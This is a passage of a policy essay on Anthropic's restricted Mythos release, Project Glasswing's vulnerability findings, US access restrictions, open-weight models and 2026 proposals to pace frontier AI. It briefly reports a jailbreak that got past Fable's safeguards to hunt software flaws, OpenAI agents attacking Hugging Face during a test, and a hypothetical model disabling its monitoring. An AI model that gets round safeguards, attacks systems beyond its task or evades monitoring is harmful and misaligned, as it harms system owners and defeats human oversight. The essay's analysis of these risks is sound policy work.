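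Suppose skilled testers can break into 50 of 1,000 simulated hospital networks using existing tools and the closed models anyone can buy, and 53 with a new open model. The new model's marginal risk is 3 networks in 1,000, although a headline might report 53. If hospitals could stop the three extra attacks by installing an update, there would be little reason to ban the model.

The answer depends on when the official applies the test. If the open model were the first of its kind available to the public, the testers might break into 200 networks, and its marginal risk would be 150. A year later, with several equally good models in circulation, one more would add almost no risk. The test can therefore support delaying the first such release, but not blocking another once several are available.

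Comparing each model with its predecessor can also miss a gradual increase in risk. If ten successive models each add 3 networks, each one looks harmless, but together they add 30. An official could avoid this by comparing new models with the tools of a fixed year, though that would attribute to each new model risks that others had already created.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the restricted release on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source security.

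The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Maintainers had fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them. The developer Simon Willison, who writes independently about AI, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*).

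By May 22 the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. Anthropic concluded that finding flaws was now easier than checking them, reporting them and writing repairs, or "patches", and that people could not keep up with this work.

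This was clearest in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects. Mythos Preview estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws, and reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

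Counts that include flaws of every severity cover a longer period. As of May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list by Coopersmith (2026). By November 2, the dashboard showed 5,087 reported and 629 patched (Anthropic (2026)). The share with a known patch had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of the flaws had been reported only recently, so maintainers had had little time to patch them.

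Companies that repair their own code have been much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product for businesses, they used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These companies had paid engineers and did not need permission from outsiders to change the code.

#### How much the project achieved

Outsiders have found the project's results hard to judge. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

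VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records and only 217 marked as fixed. It also found that Anthropic was credited with 442 entries in the main public catalog of software flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total, and that attackers had used only two of them.

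The German site KIberblick checked these figures in *Glasswing* (2026) and found them accurate but partly misread. The 217 covers only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the dashboard's 629 covers every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. Neither figure includes what partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products. But KIberblick agrees that the project has put a heavy burden on maintainers. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws and confirmed 6 as minor.

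VulnCheck's count of two exploited flaws is weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Few attackers had a model like Mythos Preview during those months, which was the purpose of the restriction. The count would be low if the restriction worked, but also if most of the flaws were of no use to criminals.

By late May Anthropic had also reported 1,129 flaws without reviewing them first, at the maintainers' request. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends such unreviewed reports to open-source projects that opt in (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers get warnings sooner but have to check them themselves, and they may need help fixing flaws more than they need more reports.

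### The government's restrictions

The US government became involved within weeks. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organizations. The University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* reports that in early May the administration met the heads of the leading AI companies and proposed mandatory pre-release checks modeled on drug approval.

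| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic | Offers Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations |
| June 2 | Anthropic | Announces access for about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| June 9 | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5 to the public with safeguards; trusted organizations get Mythos 5, without them |
| June 12 | US government | Bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic disables them for everyone |
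| June 26 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners |
| June 30 | US government | Lifts the restrictions on Fable 5, which returns the next day |
| October 6 | Anthropic | Opens three levels of access for security professionals |

The June 12 order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate citizens from other users, so it shut both models down for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* says that Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that let the model search for software flaws.

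In reply, Anthropic made what amounts to a marginal risk argument in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. If so, leaving Fable available added little danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so the public could not compare the two accounts.

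The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. Organizations that Anthropic had trusted with the unrestricted version lost access along with everyone else, though they could still use the company's other models.

The order shows all three signs of an extraordinary intervention listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on emergency powers. The government acted on a harm that had not yet happened, made a company bear the burden of what criminals might do, and bypassed the normal lawmaking process. By the essay's standard, the order needed a strong public justification, which it did not have.

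Some safety advocates disliked it too. *AI #173*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, calls the measures "stupid new export controls". Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 but said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. In early July, *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) still described US AI policy as a mess.

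The dispute ended with an informal agreement. Anthropic developed a system for detecting and blocking jailbreak attempts, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly says that the company agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity. These steps may make the next release safer, but an informal agreement gives other companies no clear standard to meet and gives officials influence over a company whose politics they might dislike. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that access restrictions deserve scrutiny for this reason.

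Limits on customer access also don't restrict how a developer uses its own model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model OpenAI held back in June, was among the models that attacked Hugging Face in July during an OpenAI test.

### How long a restriction can last

Anthropic never expected the restriction to work for long. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), it predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given the same range for Chinese developers in April, while Mowshowitz guessed that they would need at least a year.

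These are forecasts by people who follow the field closely, not measurements. Scott Alexander of the AI 2027 group puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones and says the gap has stayed about that size for several years (Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*). That gap could be longer or shorter for cyberattacks. The Chinese security company 360 announced by early July that it had built a tool to match Mythos, though a company's announcement is weak evidence of what its product can do.

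While officials argued about Mythos, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of V4-Pro on April 24, and professional security testers were soon trying to use it to find flaws. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* points out that the White House cannot impose access rules on a model that people have already downloaded. Restricting Mythos helps only while it remains clearly better than the models anyone can get for free.

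In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. The research firm IDC (2026) says the release drew new attention to reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the government to restrict open models linked to unauthorized distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's model). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Unauthorized copying and danger are separate reasons to ban a model, but a ban for either reason would also protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheap competition. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about concentrated power applies directly here.

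Alexander is neutral about open models. He doubts they can remain available forever, but he would not spend political effort on banning them now. If the companies' models are trustworthy, he argues, their six-month lead over open models gives everyone time to prepare for an open model that isn't trustworthy. This argument is close to Toner's adaptation buffer and brings Alexander, a prominent safety advocate, close to the skeptics' policy. But it depends on someone using the six months well. Almost seven months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

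Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, opposes using Mythos as a reason to restrict them, but he is unsure how bad the security problem is. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he asks how much of the most important software people can fix during months of private access, and what they will never fix. The answers matter more than the exact size of the gap between closed and open models, because a flaw in an abandoned program will still be there after two years.

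### Attack and defense

Security specialists disagree about whether these models favor attackers or defenders. Joshua Saxe, who opposed the June order, argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that defenders benefited from earlier tools that both sides could use. His examples are strong encryption, which the US government tried to limit in the 1990s, and programs that automate security testing, which people later worried about. Steve Blank argues in *Anthropic Mythos* that the model favors attackers, at least for a while.

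The record so far suggests that whether these models help defenders more than attackers depends on who has to make the repair. Mozilla can search Firefox, write a patch and send it to users, so it gains a great deal from a model that finds flaws. A hospital can't rewrite the software in a ten-year-old scanner, so it has to wait for the manufacturer's update, test it and find a time to turn the scanner off. Meanwhile, an attacker needs to find only one machine that hasn't been updated.

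Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual because organizations change slowly, and the slow patching supports this view. But here the slow organizations are mostly the defenders, while criminal gangs can adopt new tools without institutional approval. If capabilities spread faster than repairs, Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of diffusion undermines their confidence that AI favors defense.

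The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom Mowshowitz quotes, distinguishes two senses in which a technology might be normal. It might have normal properties, which Lazar thinks is plainly false of AI, or it might be subject to the same social and political limits as other technologies. Mythos found thousands of flaws that people had missed, so its properties are hard to call normal. Fixing those flaws is still subject to an ordinary social limit, since it means waiting months for volunteers to write patches.

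Slow patching also becomes more dangerous as more people obtain good models. Suppose attackers have a 1 in 300 chance of finding an unpatched flaw on any given day. Their chance of finding it within 90 days is 1 − (299/300)⁹⁰, or about 26%. If AI raises the daily chance to 1 in 60, the 90-day chance rises to about 78%. Patching the flaw after 30 days instead of 90 would reduce that to about 40%.

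Anthropic acted on similar reasoning in November. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it cut the time it normally gives maintainers before publishing the details of a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in 2027. It made the change because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw (Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). A shorter deadline should speed up repairs where a maintainer has the time, but where nobody does, attackers will learn about an unrepaired flaw up to two months earlier.

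Industrial systems are a partial exception. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises and was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step intrusion, which would take people about 20 hours. But according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, the model was weakest on old, custom-built and industrial systems, and it stalled in a simulation of an industrial system. That weakness may not last, since Anthropic reported in a May update that the model had completed both of the institute's simulations. The weakness would also limit defenders, who need the same ability to find flaws in a water plant's controls.

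Matthews reports that outages and cyberattacks in the United States and elsewhere in the autumn increased concern about security. Attackers disrupted hospitals and companies long before these models existed, so the incidents don't settle the argument about AI. To learn whether AI has shifted the balance between attackers and defenders, investigators would need to establish what tools the attackers used and whether the attacks would have failed without them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring this balance in each field, and incident reports that recorded these two facts would be a good start.

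### Who went without

In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best defensive tools. Its program had about 200 members after the expansion, at most one for every thousand that would need the tools. The company had chosen organizations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. This was a sensible way to allocate scarce access, because one repair at Microsoft protects all of Microsoft's customers, but it did less for a town with its own billing system or a hospital with unusual equipment.

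Restricting access also left out countries. *The Making of a Mythos* (2026), an Indian commentary, complained in May that access to these models was becoming unequal while India still had old systems to modernize or replace. The June order showed that even a country with access could lose it overnight because of a decision in Washington. A government that draws this lesson may invest in open models that nobody can switch off, which would further weaken the restriction.

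Restrictions can also leave the victim of an attack worse equipped than the attacker. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes an attack in which the victim was at this disadvantage because the attacker's operator had switched off its own model's restrictions. OpenAI had done this in the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The firm concludes that limiting defenders' tools gives almost no protection against a state, an insider or a laboratory that has turned off its safeguards. This is persuasive about those attackers, but many criminals are none of these and may have nothing better than a public model with its safeguards on.

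Anthropic has since widened access. Under the October program, security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, each with its most capable models and fewer of the usual blocks. A separate program brings Claude to companies that defend industrial systems. Both programs still require defenders to apply and get Anthropic's approval.

### Is a staged release nonproliferation or resilience?

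Narayanan and Kapoor describe nonproliferation as a way of thinking as well as a set of laws. They list those who might control an AI system from the most central to the most local: governments, model developers, application developers, deploying organizations, and users. Nonproliferation puts control as near the top of this list as possible, while resilience usually puts it as near the bottom as possible. Project Glasswing put control near the top, since one company decided who could use the model. But the hundreds of engineers who then repaired their own software were doing what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

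Looking at what happens during the delay is therefore more useful than classifying the whole program. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) similarly argue that policymakers are wrong to treat openness as a choice between "open" and "closed". A developer can give a model to 50 organizations, then to 200, then to anyone who passes a check, and finally to the public with safeguards. The restriction supports resilience if each step follows a round of repairs, but it is only nonproliferation if access stays narrow and the repairs don't get done.

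The April release meets this standard fairly well. Anthropic said from the start that it hoped to make such models widely available, paid for defenders to use the model, and began selling a version with safeguards within about two months. The release did less well on repairs, because the volunteers making them needed help from engineers more than access to the model. The June 12 order does not meet the standard at all, because it did nothing to help defenders use the extra time and took tools away from some of them.

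The restricted release also showed the fragility that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Within weeks, an unauthorized group had gained access to Mythos through an outside contractor, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Adding defenders makes the program more useful but also harder to protect, because it creates more ways in. A planner should assume that a restricted model will leak and ask whether the delay is still worthwhile. For Mythos it probably was, because partners had fixed many serious flaws by the time anyone else could have used the model widely.

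A head start for defenders may achieve less against other dangers. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei expects a similar jump in AI's biological abilities on a similar timescale. A browser company can patch millions of computers in a day, but nobody can immunize millions of people that quickly, and new vaccines take time to make. Narayanan and Kapoor would respond with controls on dangerous materials and screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would help whether or not AI was involved. A safety advocate could support all of these measures and still want the model withheld until they were in place.

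## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

In the autumn of 2026, several safety advocates asked developers to slow work on new models, which withholding a finished model does not do. Amodei wants companies to make models more capable only as fast as safety research can keep up. The AI Futures Project wants them to stop their research while the United States tries to negotiate with China, and Dan Hendrycks has also called for a pause. Skeptics and safety advocates are less likely to agree on these measures than on any others, but skeptics already recommend some parts of Amodei's plan.

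### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The other is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors.

The most detailed evidence is METR's November report, which found that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 until then, probably mainly because of AI. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, and that a naive extrapolation would bring full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. But METR studied only one company, and its estimate of the speedup ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3 times, so a year's progress would now take between four and about nine months.

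One doubling also does not show that the pace will double again. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process into three links: better models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The total effort also depends on computing power for experiments. METR's findings convinced Davidson that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, but changed his view of the second only slightly. Research has sped up without running short of computing power, which rules out the most extreme claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still slow it later.

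Some invented numbers show why the links matter. Suppose each improvement leads to another that is three quarters as large. A first gain of 10 points brings 7.5 more, then about 5.6, and the total never passes 40. If each improvement is instead 1.2 times as large as the last, the gains are 10, 12 and 14.4 points, and keep growing. After one or two rounds, an outsider would struggle to tell which path a company was on. Davidson is therefore more confident that AI will soon automate AI research than that an intelligence explosion will follow.

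Anthropic's speed-up may also have a more ordinary explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced "reasoning" models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit later. In that case, its pace would have risen once and would not necessarily rise again.

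Reinforcement learning cannot explain a second set of figures, from OpenAI. In November the company published the "pretraining loss" of 13 models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

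But this acceleration may also have an ordinary cause. Another pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the benefits of two years' research almost at once. A company that catches up on delayed work will improve steeply even if people did all the research.

These explanations are plausible, though neither commenter claims to have proved them. They are somewhat less convincing because, together, they require two companies to have had unrelated spurts at around the same time. They can be tested in 2027, when a one-time gain should level off and a self-reinforcing one should not. Safety advocates think it is dangerous to wait until then.

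### Amodei's plan

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, roughly the access that an employee has. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment, including during training. Second, companies in democratic countries would set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard compliance is to check.

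Amodei wants companies to spend enough time making each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have, but he does not want them to stop training models. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

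In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, he turned the plan into five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models.
- Every frontier developer would have embedded evaluators.
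- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would also pace the frontier more generally. Lifland, replying for the AI Futures Project, indicates that Amodei favors blocking models that reach certain levels of ability until safety and security have improved to match.

The government could also stop a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

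The speed limit is the most original part. Amodei proposes that a significantly more capable model should spend its first 60 to 90 days without helping to improve future models, and an agency could make the wait much longer. The limit is meant to draw a line within recursive self-improvement, which he points out is a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and make chips work more efficiently, and nobody objects to that. At the other extreme, each model would build its successor, and no person would understand any of it.

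Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators and is trying a 14-day version of the wait. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently did not expect these steps to cost the company much.

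### How much time a waiting period buys

A 60-day wait sets a company's progress back by less than 60 days, because its researchers can keep using their previous model. Suppose the old model lets them work three times as fast as they could alone, and the new one would let them work four times as fast. In 60 days with the old model they do what would take 45 days with the new one, so they lose 15 days. These losses add up with each new model, and they are larger when the new model is a bigger improvement on the old.

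Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the total delay to the automation of research and white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the total delay to superintelligence.

| Length of wait | Delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
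|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland stresses that his figures are medians with a lot of uncertainty. He also generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only a model with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by introducing ten small improvements instead of one large one. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

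Under this model, a 60-day wait would give safety researchers about four months, but Amodei hopes for a year or two. Coordination between companies and the power to block models could provide more time, but he has given a specific length only for the wait.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) scorns the 14 days. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had accused Amodei of proposing to slow down to 50, but now thinks 85 would be more accurate. He thinks the driver has to stop. He supposes that runaway self-improvement would pass through six more generations of Claude, in which case the 14-day waits would delay it by at most 84 days.

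### The case for a pause

The AI Futures Project wants developers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland says this would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. The American government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, developers would resume work, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. Meanwhile, the United States would look for ways to slow China down.

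Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about how long alignment will take. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland thinks researchers need many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with help from AI. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States cannot slow down long enough on its own.

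If Amodei is right that a year or two would make a large difference, the United States might be able to slow down for most of that time without falling behind China. On Lifland's view, a domestic slowdown only postpones the danger, and a treaty is the main hope. His fallback plan still resembles Amodei's main plan, since both would have American companies go slowly while staying ahead of China.

They also disagree about what to limit. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. An inspector can check compliance with such a cap by counting chips, without deciding whether a model is safe. Amodei's approach depends on that decision, which Lifland thinks would be contested because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle it. Lifland would still let the government block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh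 the public's interest against their own.

The two hold similar positions on the rest of the legislation. Lifland supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and he calls a 60- to 90-day wait a good first step.

### Why skeptics expect outside limits

Narayanan argues that people who infer an intelligence explosion from Anthropic's figures are skipping several steps. A company can delegate a task to AI without fully automating it. It can automate every task that someone can specify and still need people for the essential but hard-to-describe work between those tasks. Even fully automating a process may not speed up progress.

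One reason for this last doubt is what Narayanan calls the production-progress paradox. Individual scientists have become more productive, but by most measures science as a whole has been slowing down. Laboratories can count papers or experiments as they appear, but people recognize real progress only in retrospect, so researchers tend to maximize output rather than progress. AI may make this worse, because if every researcher consults the same few models, their ideas will become more alike. He thinks it is too early to know whether this will hurt the AI companies.

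The METR report is evidence against part of this argument. METR measured how fast the models improved, rather than how much code the company produced, and found that the pace had increased. Benchmark scores measure progress imperfectly, as CRUX has shown, but much better than counts of papers or lines of code do.

Narayanan also argues that even successful self-improvement would meet limits outside the laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well discover drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would quickly cure most diseases. But such limits apply most strongly to uses of AI that need other people's cooperation. They are less reassuring about the danger that worries Amodei most, because agents that spread across the internet do not need to run a clinical trial or persuade a hospital to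 adopt them.

Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if companies achieve recursive self-improvement. They take that possibility seriously, and their new organization, STABL, plans to measure progress toward it and give early warning of its effects. But in its announcement, five days after METR's report, STABL also expressed surprise that some of the AI industry's strongest critics rely mainly on slowing AI's capabilities. It argued that these critics and the industry's leaders both wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society.

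The announcement said that slowing change can "buy valuable time", but this referred to limits on AI adoption, not pauses in research. Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have judged Amodei's plan part by part, so their likely verdict has to be inferred from the two tests in their 2025 essay: a measure should be widely acceptable, and it should do no harm if its main assumption is wrong.

### Evaluators and disclosure

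Embedded evaluators are clearly useful under either view of AI. If AI is a normal technology, they can check whether a company reports its security failures honestly, and if AI is about to improve itself, they can be the first outsiders to notice. An evaluator who could talk to every team at OpenAI might have connected the message board that staff saw in May with the agents' activity in July, before the agents reached Hugging Face.

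Evaluators could also help skeptics answer their own questions. An evaluator with an employee's level of access could repeat CRUX's research experiment on an unrestricted version of the Anthropic model that CRUX could not use, and publish the score.

Critics mainly doubt that the arrangement can be enforced. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why anyone should expect the industry to police itself when Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He adds in a summary for his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR cannot fine Anthropic, and because the arrangement is voluntary, Anthropic can end it. Salvaggio also notes METR's close ties to the industry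 it monitors.

Karpf's objection to the voluntary version is a good one. Amodei's November proposal partly answers it, because the law would require every frontier developer to admit evaluators and would let the government act on their findings. Amodei also says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry. But a law would have to settle who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and what they may publish. METR could not examine OpenAI's safeguards after the Hugging Face attack because it had agreed not to, and a legal right of access would be worth little if companies could still set such terms.

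Disclosure of internal progress also passes. On December 4 Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing its pretraining loss over time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that AI companies rarely share such data. The curves give outsiders evidence for arguments about the speed of research, and gw and METR are already using them this way. The curves also reveal a trend without revealing the methods behind it, which may partly solve the problem of how to warn the public about a breakthrough without teaching competitors to copy it.

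Skeptics should also like Amodei's views on the reach of federal law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting any federal bill mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. Under the bill he wants, a company that complied could still be sued if it had failed to take reasonable care. Narayanan and Kapoor favor several regulators over one and consider liability a useful but limited tool.

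### The speed limit

Although the waiting period is designed to prevent an intelligence explosion, it comes close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by robust, because it does little harm if its main assumption is false. How much it slows a company down depends on how much better the new model is at research. If AI contributes little to progress, researchers lose almost nothing by using last month's model for another 60 days, and customers can still buy the new one. If AI contributes a great deal, the wait slows the company more, but that is when safety advocates most want it.

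A legally required wait might even reduce the concentration of power slightly. Anthropic applies its own 14-day wait only to models that advance the frontier. If a law did the same, only the leading company would have to wait, so the companies behind it could catch up a little.

Narayanan has also called full recursive self-improvement a better target for regulation than computing power. In the same note he welcomed an OpenAI statement that nobody should pursue it until they can do so safely. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had responded favorably to Amodei's first essay, according to Karpf. So a leading skeptic and two of the largest developers agree that AI should not build its own successors without human oversight. No AI system can do this yet, so the agreement has not required anyone to give anything up.

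This agreement may be harder to maintain when someone has to write the rule. Amodei would limit when a company may use a new model for research, and Narayanan wants people to keep enough points of control in the process. A company could do one without the other. It might wait 90 days and then let the model run all its research with no human involvement, which would satisfy the waiting period but defeat its purpose. Another company might use its newest model on the first day but have researchers who understand the work approve each important decision. That would break Amodei's rule but might satisfy Narayanan. A law could require both, and the wait would help with supervision by giving people time to understand a model before they had to oversee its work.

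### Caps, blocks and pauses

The power to block a model raises the same difficulty as the ban on risky releases in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Officials would have to judge a risk "unacceptable" before anyone had been hurt, and a company that found their forecast far-fetched would have good reason to feel wronged. If an embedded evaluator had seen the model disable its monitoring, skeptics could examine that evidence without accepting any theory about superintelligence, but if officials cited only the model's test scores, the dispute over SB 1047 would start again.

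Amodei's version is at least less extraordinary than the June 12 order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, because Congress would pass the law and companies would know the procedure in advance. The government would also hold a developer responsible for its own model, not only for what criminals might do with it.

Shared limits need a measure of progress, and the obvious candidates are all flawed. Narayanan dislikes thresholds based on computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan is open to shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks. One problem is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. A company could stay at the limit and still use that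 stage to make its model much better at hacking.

Coordination among companies also raises the skeptics' worry about concentrated power. If five companies decide together how fast to improve their products, they may also protect themselves from other competitors. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals may agree on. Pachocki's version, in which each company makes its own promise, may avoid a formal agreement, but each company could then drop its promise.

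A full pause does worst on these tests. It rests on a belief that many reasonable people reject, and it would stop lawful work across a whole field. It would also keep today's leading companies ahead, though safety advocates can reply that it would restrain those companies most. Patients waiting for treatments that better AI might help find could also object. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived.

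The skeptics' own theory weakens this last objection. If AI's benefits depend mainly on how quickly hospitals, firms and schools learn to use it, a one-year pause in capabilities development would delay those benefits very little. Doctors could spend the year putting existing models to use. People who expect a new model to transform medicine within months have much more reason to object to the delay than people who expect diffusion to take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor must therefore base most of their case against a short pause on enforcement, power and the state's right to impose it.

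### Would a pause require broad surveillance?

Another objection is that a government can stop AI research only by watching a great many people and computers. As training costs fall, governments enforcing a pause would have to monitor ever smaller data centers, the same problem Narayanan and Kapoor see in nonproliferation. Officials could also use the monitoring for other purposes.

Supporters of a slowdown can answer that the leading companies train their models in enormous data centers, which are hard to hide. Inspectors could check chips and electricity use without reading anyone's messages. A state that already licenses nuclear plants could inspect a few dozen such sites without a new kind of police force.

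The reply works better for a short pause than for a long one. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and that the number needed halves every year. After two years it takes 25,000 chips, which are still hard to hide. After five years it takes about 3,000, and after ten about 100, which would fit in an office building. Lifland thinks the world needs many years of slowdown, so his plan would eventually run into this problem.

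Stopping research as well as training would help, because research makes training cheaper. But it would also require closer monitoring, because a training run needs a huge data center, while a scientist can test some ideas on a few chips or work them out on paper. A cap on computing power avoids the most intrusive monitoring by leaving small experiments alone, but those experiments could still lead to discoveries that make training cheaper.

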